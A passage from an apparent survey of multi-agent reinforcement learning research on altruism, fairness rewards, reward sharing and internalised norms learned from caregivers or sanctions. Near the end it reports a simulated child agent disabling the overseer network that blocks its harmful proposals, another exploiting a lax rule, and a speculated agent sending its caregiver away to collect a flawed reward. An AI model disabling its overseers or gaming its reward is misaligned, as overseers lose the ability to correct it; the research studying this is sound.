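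Helping a defector takes less concern than helping a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the co-player 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses it 2 points and gives 3. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators. Two such agents are in effect playing Chicken, and if they don't randomise, they settle with one cooperating and the other exploiting it. Together they earn 5 points, compared with 2 if both were selfish and 6 if both cooperated. Moderate concern for others can thus divide a group into agents that cooperate and agents that exploit them.

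*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) connects rewards of this kind to interdependence theory in social psychology. The theory holds that people transform a game's stated payoffs, the "given matrix", according to how they value other people's outcomes, and then act on the resulting "effective matrix".

### How much concern two games require

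No one can read such thresholds off a payoff table for a game like Cleanup. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated them by experiment. In their set-up, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so its total is

uᵢ = s · rᵢ + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum covers the agent's co-players. A game's self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. Dividing the formula by s gives the earlier one, with a weight of w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s) on each co-player's reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, w = 2/3 corresponds to s = 0.6.

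Willis and colleagues used games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. They first trained one agent alone, then added others without any sharing of rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but performance collapsed in groups of five to seven. They then lowered s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, in steps. They trained the selfish agents further at each step until the group's total reward was statistically as good as the best they had measured.

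In Commons Harvest, seven agents earned a total reward of 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, the paper's version of Cleanup, the total rose from 4,173 at s = 0.29 to 4,613 at s = 0.25. The self-interest level was therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. In terms of w, an agent had to value each co-player's apple at about two-fifths of its own in Commons Harvest and about half in Clean Up. These figures partly measure how hard it is to leave a selfish equilibrium. Agents that had trained only alone, and so had never learned to compete, came to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly.

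A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, and sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 split among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones, because it gets a share when its co-players eat some of the extra mushrooms. Agents that started training in a full group missed this delayed benefit and ate almost only red. They lacked foresight, and correcting their behaviour would not have required more concern for others.

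### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a concern for fairness, using a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. With N players, agent i's total is

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term lowers the total when co-players are ahead of the agent, and the β term lowers it when they are behind. Hughes and colleagues describe these terms as crude models of envy and guilt.

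In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilty agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − 5β for defecting, so it cooperates if β ≥ 0.4. Facing a defector, it gets −5α for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it always defects. With β ≥ 0.4, the game therefore becomes a Stag Hunt, whereas an agent with w ≥ 2/3 cooperates whatever the other player does.

A designer can also combine altruism with guilt. If the reward is r₁ + w · r₂ − β · max(r₁ − r₂, 0), the agent cooperates with a cooperator when 3w + 5β ≥ 2, and with a defector when w ≥ 1/4. Setting w = 0.3 and β = 0.25 satisfies both conditions, although with these weights neither term alone would make the agent cooperate with a cooperator. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues got a larger harvest from altruistic agents and a more even division from agents averse to being ahead, and combining the two terms might achieve both.

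In a game that lasts many steps, players eat their apples at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where λ, like γ, controls how fast old rewards fade. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β looks tiny, but an agent pays the penalty at every step while it is ahead. If the running total fades by 2.5 per cent per step, a lead of one apple over every co-player eventually costs 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice what the apple was worth.

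Guilt worked well in Cleanup only when it was widespread, because guilty agents were easy to exploit. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalty helps by arriving early. Without it, an agent that keeps eating while the river gets dirtier would learn of the harm only much later, when the apples stop growing. So some of the improvement came from better-timed feedback and doesn't depend on what the agent values.

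Envy worked better in Harvest, where even one envious agent in five could make the harvest sustainable. That agent fined the others with a beam that took 50 points from the target and 1 from the user, and the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. The other four agents held back because of an ordinary external incentive, though it came from the fifth agent's social preference.

In a two-room game, the agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the uneaten apples from the richer agent's room. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so. Aversion to inequality therefore differs from concern for others, since harming the better-off player also reduces inequality.

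### A target for the division of rewards

Social value orientation is a psychologist's term for how someone prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle. If r is an agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of its co-players, the observed angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it has as much as its average co-player, and at 90° it has nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and its total is

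u = r − k · |θ* − θ|

The weight k applies to the gap between the two angles, not to the co-players' rewards. The reward angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so it is 45° whether everyone eats 1 apple or everyone eats 100, and an agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, with five agents playing at a time. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches, and a patch never recovers once it is empty. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total return, with the equality score in brackets.

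| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

In HarvestPatch, agents that all aimed for an equal division achieved one, but they collected hardly more reward than selfish agents. Populations of pure altruists collected much more in total, but with very unequal results. Each altruist aimed to have less than the others, which they could not all achieve at once. Most supported the group while a few consumed the proceeds, contrary to their own target.

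McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences help, but their comparison doesn't isolate diversity. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no population had every agent at 75°. When both kinds of population averaged 45°, the mixed ones did only slightly better, and the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. The less extreme target may explain much of the gain.

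The preferences shaped how individual agents behaved. In one successful mixed population in each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also tended to go to the river while apples were still in view, whereas agents following their short-term interest would have waited for the orchard to run out.

### Agents with unequal prospects

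Fairness terms compare rewards, which makes sense only if equal behaviour would earn equal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both stay silent, the first offender serves 1 year and the repeat offender 6. If both confess, they serve 2 and 7. If only the first offender confesses, they serve 0 and 8, and if only the repeat offender confesses, they serve 3 and 5.

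The repeat offender saves one year by confessing, whatever its partner does. Confessing also narrows the gap between their sentences by three years, so under the inequity aversion formula, envy raises the advantage of confessing to 1 + 3α. Guilt weakens the first offender's incentive to confess, and if β ≥ 1/3 the first offender stays silent whatever its partner does. The repeat offender therefore exploits the first offender's silence, and they serve eight years in total instead of the seven they would have served if both had stayed silent.

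Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's running total against the lowest and highest values it has had so far:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

When both prisoners in the example stay silent, measuring each sentence against that prisoner's own range gives both a value of 0.67, so there is no gap to cause guilt or envy. Another change applies stricter standards to agents with more influence over the environment. In experiments with unequal agents, these changes led to cooperation faster than the original fairness methods did.

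This correction has a drawback when poverty is itself the injustice. An agent that has only ever received small rewards has a narrow range, so a slightly larger reward gives it a score near 1, and its richer co-players incur no guilt penalty.

Most of these rewards also require every player's score, which an agent outside a simulation would seldom have. Demir and colleagues replaced the scores with feedback from an agent's surroundings and report that their methods worked about as well. The estimates that Mohamed and colleagues' agents made from observed behaviour are another substitute for the scores.

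### Seeing a need and sharing it

An agent might notice that another is in need without having any reason to help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) separates noticing the need from having a motive to help, using a game modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has all the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

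The agents' rewards are homeostatic, meaning that they depend on keeping an internal state near a desired level. If D, the drive, measures how far the agent is from that level, its reward is

r = β(D before − D after)

where β here just sets the scale. In some versions, Yoshida and Man coupled the possessor's drive to its partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

They compared four possessors. One did not observe its partner's energy and was not coupled to it, one could only observe it, one was only coupled to it, and one was both coupled to it and able to observe it. The two without coupling rarely passed food, so their episodes stayed short. Both coupled possessors kept their partners alive. The one that couldn't observe its partner's energy passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it, while the one that could observe it passed food more selectively.

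This result follows largely from the rewards. Eating is always the better action for the possessor's own energy, so information about its partner gave it no reason to do anything else. Even the threat of ending the episode gave it little reason to help, because its rewards are changes in drive. Without discounting, they add up to β times the difference between its first and last drive, however long it lives. Coupling changes only the possessor's reward, so a partner's hunger does not weaken the possessor itself. It puts a weight of w = 0.5 on the partner's reward, which here depends on need instead of apples.

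Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, removed the possessor's direct access to its partner's energy. Each agent now had an "expression", five numbers that the same fixed network computed from its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same inference on its partner's expression. In a version where the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, pairs survived for about 350 steps if it could only observe its partner, 2,147 on average if it was coupled to the energy it inferred, and more than 2,600 with both observation and coupling.

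A possessor with only the coupling and an untrained decoder, which gave meaningless readings, still kept the pair alive for 1,628 steps on average. Yoshida and Man do not explain this result, but it means that long survival in this game does not prove the possessor understood its partner's need.

### Rewards that evolve

In all these experiments, a person wrote the social preference. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let evolution find it instead. Each agent had a policy and a small reward network, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward:

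u = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f lists the players' recent rewards, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, v and b are weights that evolve. The agents learned their policies in the ordinary way, from the reward for apples plus this intrinsic reward. On a slower timescale, the program copied the more successful reward networks with small random changes.

When each agent had its own reward network and met co-players at random, evolution tended to favour selfish networks. In Cleanup, these groups did no better than agents without a reward network, whose total reward ended up near zero. Cooperation evolved when the program grouped cooperative agents together, but the same grouping had no effect on agents without reward networks. Cooperation also evolved in random groups if all five players shared one reward network and the program selected networks by the group's total reward. These groups did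 about as well as agents with a preference that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

In Cleanup, the evolved networks mainly rewarded an agent when other agents received rewards. In Harvest, the evolved preferences were more complicated, perhaps because an agent also had to respond to co-players that took too much.

Wang and colleagues evolved the agents' concern for others instead of writing it by hand, but they still had to choose what evolution would select for. They scored each reward network by the whole group's harvest. When they instead used each agent's own return, with agents grouped at random, altruism did not evolve. This resembles Gintis's model, in which altruism survives only while society keeps teaching it.

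### A disposition or a permanent incentive?

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines social value orientation in psychology as a construct reflecting a person's preference, and in reinforcement learning as an intrinsic motivation that transforms an agent's reward. Unlike a preference, which is part of the person, an intrinsic reward may be only a line of code in the training program, so the word "intrinsic" can wrongly suggest that the agent has a disposition to help.

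There is still a good argument for calling the result a disposition. People who care about others presumably also find it rewarding when others do well, and we don't call their sympathy a bribe. An agent with w = 0.7 does best by cooperating even in a single game with a stranger that can never repay or punish it, whereas a selfish reciprocator cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. Co-players can't remove the agent's preference by leaving or withholding rewards. On this view, deleting the preference is more like a brain injury than abolishing a fine. If a kind woman lost all sympathy after a stroke and stopped helping people, we wouldn't conclude that she had only been responding to incentives.

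Reward sharing can also be seen as an incentive. Willis and colleagues present theirs as a contract, and suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits so that each has an interest in the others' catch. After training with shared rewards, one of their Clean Up agents cleaned full time, ate no apples and received a share of the others' rewards. The agent's reward formula is the same as an altruist's, up to a constant factor, but it equally well describes a worker on commission, who needn't care about the people whose success increases that commission.

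The coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy strengthens this argument. Its reward depended on whether its partner was hungry, but its policy couldn't distinguish a hungry partner from a well-fed one. It had learned that passing food increased its reward on average. The concern for a hungry partner was in the reward function rather than in the policy that chose the actions.

Each argument is persuasive about a different kind of agent. If an agent keeps its reward function after release and continues to learn from it, the function is a lasting part of the agent, and the comparison with human sympathy is reasonable. Wang's reward networks could work like this, and so could the possessor that infers its partner's need for itself. There would be an even stronger case for calling a reward the agent's own if the agent had learned it, for example from others' approval. But if the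 reward function is used only during training, the released agent has only its policy. Its concern for others is then whatever the policy has learned, which we can't determine from the reward formula. The same applies to language models trained on moral rewards.

### Deleting the term

Deleting w, the weight on other agents' rewards, has no effect on a frozen policy that can't observe its reward, and the same is true of removing a fine. If the agent keeps learning, its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma should fade, as cooperation did when Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner. Neither result would show whether the agent was concerned for others or only acted for the reward it got when they did well.

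Wang and colleagues' policies take their latest intrinsic reward as an input, so setting it to zero would change what they observe even with frozen weights. Any change in behaviour would be hard to interpret, because the agent might be reacting to an unfamiliar input. Hughes and colleagues penalise some agents for earning more than others. These agents observe every player's running reward total, so they could still observe the inequality after the penalty was removed.

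Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, came closest to a fair test, because the agents had already encountered the absence of a social preference in training. Each training episode used new random weights for how much the agents shared in one another's rewards. The agents saw only noisy readings of these weights, each with a number showing how unreliable it was. Baker expected agents to learn reciprocity under these conditions, because an agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's behaviour.

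For evaluation, he removed the shared rewards and the noise, so the agents' inputs correctly showed that each would receive only its own reward. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, agents that had trained selfishly defected against each other, while those that had trained with random preferences cooperated. The latter also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uneven information was essential, as agents that received identical readings with identical noise learned to defect.

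The agents therefore kept cooperating after the preference was removed, even though they could tell it was gone, but they still had a selfish incentive to cooperate. With two agents, Baker's procedure for forming groups leaves them with no shared rewards in about half of the training episodes. In those episodes too, an agent would have learned that cooperating with a partner that reciprocates is profitable. Training episodes had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9, well above the 0.5 that a selfish player needs to cooperate with grim trigger under these payoffs. Random preferences may have helped the agents find a reciprocal equilibrium that selfish learners miss, much as Baumann's planner did in Stag Hunt.

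The agents did not always learn to treat outsiders kindly either. In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance to keep it away from the food.

Baker also reports anecdotally that, in most environments, agents without any shared rewards generally did better when their inputs indicated that the readings were unreliable than when they indicated certainty. This bears directly on persistence, because if doing better meant cooperating more, then part of the agents' cooperation depended on the possibility that a partner's reward was still partly their own.

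## Agents that learn an internal reward from social approval

In the experiments on social preferences, a designer or an evolutionary search supplied the agent's concern for others. People learn part of theirs from parents and teachers, whose praise eventually stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) modelled this with an agent that learns to predict a caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver leaves, the agent gives itself the rewards it predicts.

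### The caregiver leaves

The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with a green square and three obstacles, whose positions change at random from one episode to the next. It can turn on the spot or step forward, and each step forward costs it 0.045. The caregiver, which exists only as a source of reward, gives the agent 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. The agent's total reward is

U = Rₑ + P · Rₛ + (1 − P) · Rᵢ

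Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which consists only of a penalty for stepping forward, and Rₛ is the caregiver's reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. Rᵢ comes from a second neural network, the internal social reward model, which predicts the reward the caregiver would give for a state and action. The agent stores the rewards it gets from the caregiver and trains this model on them. Most steps earn nothing, so the model could be right nearly all the time by predicting zero. To prevent this, each training batch contains a balanced mix of large and small rewards.

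Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained PPO agents with the caregiver for 6,000 episodes, then removed the caregiver and let the agents keep learning. Agents without the internal model soon stopped reaching the green square, much as Baumann's players stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents with the model kept reaching it as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

This is better evidence of persistence than a frozen policy could give, because the weights could change and the only remaining outside reward favoured never stepping forward. The agent also expected nothing from anyone else, since its internal reward, like a person's guilt, is part of its own state. However, the grid doesn't show whether the caregiver is present, so the policy itself probably couldn't detect that the caregiver had gone.

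The internal model also helped agents learn in new surroundings. A reward model scores one step at a time, whereas a policy has to produce a whole route, so the model may still work where the policy fails. To test this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with the caregiver and a single obstacle, then gave them another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and only the internal model to learn from. They scored the agents on 100 new episodes by the reward the caregiver would have given. The agents did significantly better than agents whose weights were frozen after the first phase. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of agents that learned the harder task from the caregiver's actual rewards, although ten runs may be too few to detect a small difference.

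All this depends on an accurate internal model. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. When the model had only a twelfth of the data, the agents' internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but they reached the green square less often. They had learned to move in loops that the faulty model rewarded. Such an agent has a lasting disposition that needs no outside reward, but not the one the caregiver was trying to teach.

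More feedback makes the learner's internal model more accurate, but it takes effort from the caregiver and delays the learner. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the learner is ready for independence, and the caregiver should leave, when the effort and delay of one more reward would outweigh the improvement in the model.

### Moving a boulder for another player

In the helping version, the caregiver rewards the agent only when another player reaches its goal. The grid now has seven blocks, and the free squares form a branching path without loops. A boulder sits at a junction between the other player and its goal, and the other player can get through only if the agent picks up the boulder and puts it down elsewhere.

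The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. Agents without the internal model then stopped helping, while agents with it kept clearing the path on new grids. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to showing an internalised prosocial disposition, because the agents with the model kept helping while their weights could still change, even though they got nothing from the player they helped or from the caregiver.

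But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built this internalisation into the agent, rather than having it emerge from training. They gave the agent a network that predicts approval and a rule that switches to the network's output when the caregiver leaves. The experiment shows that these two parts are enough to sustain helping. It also shows that this kind of learner doesn't develop a substitute when they are missing, at least in a task this simple.

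The helped player doesn't learn. It walks to its goal if there is a clear path and otherwise stays where it is. It can't learn to rely on the agent, exploit it or repay it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would keep helping a player that exploited it.

Nothing pushes the internal model to change either, because it learns only from rewards that the agent received while the caregiver was present. If it had kept learning in the caregiver's absence, when the caregiver's reward was always zero, it would have learned to predict zero, and the helping would presumably have stopped. The agent also had little incentive to stop. In the navigation task, one reward from the caregiver was worth almost nine steps forward, and nothing else the agent could do earned more reward.

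### Norms that agents stop calculating about

*Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) describes an older model in which the behaviour of other agents can undo internalisation. The agents hold explicit beliefs about norms and follow written rules for acting on them. Andrighetto and colleagues objected that reinforcement learning cannot account for compliance that no longer depends on outside enforcement. The internal reward model is one answer to that objection.

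In their simulation, 100 agents meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, after which each can give up 1 unit to take 4 from a partner that defected. Some are Q-learners with no representation of norms. Others, the internalisers, represent a norm of cooperation and begin by calculating whether to obey it, obeying only while they estimate the chance of punishment at more than 30 per cent. They also track the norm's salience, a number between 0 and 1 for how active the norm seems in the group. Once the salience is high enough and an internaliser has made the calculation often enough, it stops calculating and cooperates automatically.

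A fine from an agent that itself cooperated adds 0.33 to the salience score, or 0.99 if the punisher also states the norm. *Punish and Voice*, which compares a similar model with people playing a public-good game, also links higher cooperation to punishment combined with a statement of the norm.

At step 600, Andrighetto and colleagues made punishment impossible. Cooperation stayed stable in populations with many internalisers, but not in those with few. The Q-learners began to defect, and the internalisers saw them go unpunished. As the norm's salience fell, the internalisers went back to calculating, which favoured defection now that there was no punishment. Each cooperating neighbour adds 0.33 to the salience score and each unpunished defector subtracts 0.66, so the two cancel out when a third of an agent's neighbours defect.

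These agents can therefore keep cooperating after the threat of punishment is gone, but they stop if the rest of the group stops. Andrighetto and colleagues hold that internalisation produces new goals, but their program only makes the agent skip the calculation of whether to obey a norm. This is more like the habit of the man who puts lost property in a box, although the agent's habit is easier to break. Andrighetto and colleagues consider that an advantage, because an agent that could never return to calculating would keep obeying a norm that everyone else had abandoned.

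### Learning what a group punishes

The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) have to discover what their group approves of, whereas the internalisers know the norm from the start. Whenever an agent has another in range of its beam, a public record shows what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Each agent trains a classifier network on this record to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour in view.

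An agent then receives an internal reward of α if it zaps another when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses β if it zaps when the classifier predicts approval. In most experiments β was twice α. Obeying the norm earns no internal reward. Agents obey because a zap freezes them for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards removes them for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points. So the agents have an internal motive for punishing, but their compliance depends on an ongoing incentive.

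Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents have to share the work and agree on what work to do. In one, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half the agents prefer to eat red berries and half green. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which no apples grow if agents clean both kinds equally. Groups with the classifier agreed on one colour or one kind of pollution more fully than groups without it, and earned more even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. They punished about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from whom they punished rather than from punishing less.

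Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. If many agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those that didn't, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. The learning process was the same in the groups that chose a popular colour.

These experiments also put a learned standard under the kind of pressure that the caregiver experiment lacked. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in Cleanup, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once everyone follows a norm, the classifier sees no more examples of punishment and forgets what the group disapproved of. Another is that it learns from stray zaps that hit cooperative agents. The researchers could not establish which was responsible.

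### Rules that serve no purpose

Agents can also learn to enforce and obey rules that do no direct good. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied how such rules affect a group. Their 2021 manuscript of the same study describes a foraging game in which one kind of berry is poisonous, but its effects are delayed. Agents learned to avoid this berry better when it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished them for eating it, because the taboo made the link between the berry and its harm easier to learn. Agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce the rule.

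Surprisingly, adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's overall returns. An earlier version, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found that the benefit came in the middle stages of learning, when the extra taboo made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, presumably by giving them more practice at both. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already argued for such rules with a formal model in which groups with more of them do better, as long as the rules impose no burden.

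Neither taboo was about concern for others, since the poisonous berry harms the agent that eats it and the second berry harms nobody. Agents can evidently become good at following norms without learning what the norms are for.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether current language models can discover arbitrary norms. Each model enters a simulated place, such as a café or shop, as a newcomer with an errand to complete. The other agents follow a hidden rule, for example about which door to leave by, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the researchers test the model in new situations. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its errand without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, but 90.7 per cent when told the rule, so it found discovering the norm much harder than following it.

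The models learned mainly from their own punishments. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group. It kept to this rule even though other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and dropped it only after being penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. The benchmark doesn't show why a model complies, because each sanction also lowers the newcomer's reward.

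### Approval or the other's welfare?

An agent that learns from approval might come to value the approval itself, the act that earned it, or the benefit to someone else that the approver intended. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this problem in the case of the boulder. A caregiver might more naturally praise the agent as soon as it has moved the boulder aside, since its part is then finished. But a simple learner would conclude that moving boulders was the goal, when it was only a means of letting the other player through. It might then move boulders that were in nobody's way. To avoid this mistake, a learner would have to infer whether the caregiver approved of an act for its own sake or for what it led to.

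The caregiver in the experiment rewarded the outcome, which supports the view that the agent came to value the other player's success. The agent learned its internal reward from approval, but that reward now depends on where the other player ends up, and the agent keeps helping when nobody is left to approve. Feinberg's distinction between a motive's origin and its aim applies here, because learning what to value from a caregiver's praise is different from valuing the praise.

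The weakness of this argument is that the other player's goal was always the same green square. "The other player is on the green square" and "the other player has reached its goal" were true at the same times throughout training, so the internal model could have learned either. The first is simpler and was enough to predict the caregiver's rewards. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the other player a different destination and letting the agent see where the player was trying to go. An agent that valued the player's success would clear the new route, whereas one that had learned only the caregiver's pattern of rewards would still try to get the player to the green square, even if the player had reason to avoid it.

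*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how intrinsic a motive is by how little a person's compliance depends on outside reward. This common measure would not show whether the agent with the internal model valued the player's success or just the sight of a player on a green square, because the agent would score highly either way.

The agents in McKee and colleagues' reputation experiment and in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game (2025)* get another kind of internal reward, which depends on how much they contribute relative to the group, whether or not the contribution does any good. Mohamed and colleagues' agents instead learn from their own experience which situations are rewarding, and use this to estimate how well their co-players are doing. They can't mistake approval for welfare, because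 they receive no approval or disapproval. But they assume that their co-players find the same situations rewarding, so their estimates would be misleading in a group with different preferences.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that approval can't teach a learner concern for others if nothing in its observations, rewards or praise depends on what happens to the person its actions affect. In that case, swapping the labels "harmed" and "helped" on every outcome would leave training unchanged, so the learner can't have learned to avoid harm. The proof doesn't cover learners with richer sources of information, and Balogh notes that it doesn't show that a language model's existing knowledge about care is useless.

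In Balogh's small simulated world, people become thirsty, and the available water may be poisoned. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to rate actions from 0 to 1 by their consequences for the recipient. A veto then blocks any action rated below 0.5, provided that a better one is available. If a fraction f of the training signal comes from a source that always gives the top rating, the child's rating of a harmful act settles at

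(1 − f) · ℓ + f

where ℓ is the rating the act should have. Leaving someone thirsty should be rated 0.2, so the veto stops blocking it when f reaches 0.375. Poisoning should be rated 0, and passes the veto when f reaches 0.5. Indiscriminate approval can therefore undo what the child has learned about harm, even if the approver means well.

Balogh also gave the mother network a flawed rule that was too strict in one place and too lax in another. A child whose ratings no longer changed kept both errors. A child that went on learning from what happened to recipients corrected both. A third child's ratings also learned from its own reward, and in four runs out of five it corrected the excessive strictness but exploited the lax part of the rule. The child therefore needed evidence about the recipients to correct both of its mother's errors.

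Much of this care is also built in. Balogh fixes the list of harms before training starts, and the veto blocks some of the child's actions no matter how much it would gain from them. Like the agents that Hughes and colleagues prevented from picking apples in sparse areas, the child avoids harm partly because it has no choice, although in its case the blocked actions depend on learned ratings.

The child's underlying motives remain selfish. In one experiment, the child could disable the mother network, which interrupted the child's rewards whenever it proposed something harmful. Balogh calculated that disabling the mother would bring the child more reward if the thanks for bringing water were worth less than about 82 per cent of the reward for the child's own task. With thanks worth 3 and the task worth 6, the child often disabled the mother in each of the five runs.

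The agents in the boulder experiment never had such a choice, because they could not affect whether the caregiver stayed. If they could, an agent whose internal model rewards going round in loops might do best to send the caregiver away before the teaching was finished, because the reward formula lets it earn that reward only when the caregiver is absent (P = 0).

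## How to test whether a disposition is internal

In training, an agent that clears boulders because it values another player's success behaves just like one that only wants to see a player on a green square. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. This is an identification problem, because many motives fit the same behaviour. An experimenter has to find situations in which those motives lead to different actions.

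### Three agents that cooperate in training

Suppose three agents each play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against partners that use grim trigger. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another. All three cooperate in every round, for different reasons:

- The reciprocator counts only its own payoff. It cooperates because a defection would cost it the partner's cooperation in later rounds.
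- The altruist adds 0.75 of the partner's payoff to its own (w = 0.75) and picks the action with the higher total in the current round, ignoring later rounds.
- The habitual agent presses the left-hand button, which happens to be the one for cooperating.

The experimenter then changes one thing at a time, and the agents can tell what has changed.

| Change | Reciprocator | Altruist | Habitual agent | Which agent stands out |
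|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is the last round | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Reciprocator |
| The co-player cannot retaliate | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Reciprocator |
| The two buttons have swapped functions | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Habitual agent |
| T rises to 5.5 while the game continues | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Altruist |

When T rises to 5.5, the weight an agent must put on its partner's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The altruist now defects, because defecting gives it a total of 5.5 and cooperating gives it 5.25. The reciprocator keeps cooperating, because that earns it 30 and defecting would earn it 14.5. The higher temptation therefore makes only the altruist defect, although it is the only agent with any concern for its partner.

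An altruist that also valued later rounds would keep cooperating at T = 5.5, because defecting would end its partner's cooperation. To test such an agent, the experimenter would have to raise T in a round the agent knows is the last, where the reciprocator defects at either value of T.

Swapping the buttons in a known last round, with T back at 5, identifies the altruist in a single test, because only the altruist cooperates. The reciprocator defects because there is no later round in which the other player could return its cooperation, and the habitual agent defects because it still presses the left-hand button, which is now the button for defecting.

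These predictions fail if the agents don't understand the change. An altruist that hasn't noticed the swapped buttons, for example, will defect.

### The same agent in different groups

An observer can also learn about an agent's motives by watching it with different partners. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) ask when an observer can infer from behaviour alone how much agents care about one another. They assume a familiar social preference, in which each agent adds its co-players' average reward, weighted by λ, to its own reward.

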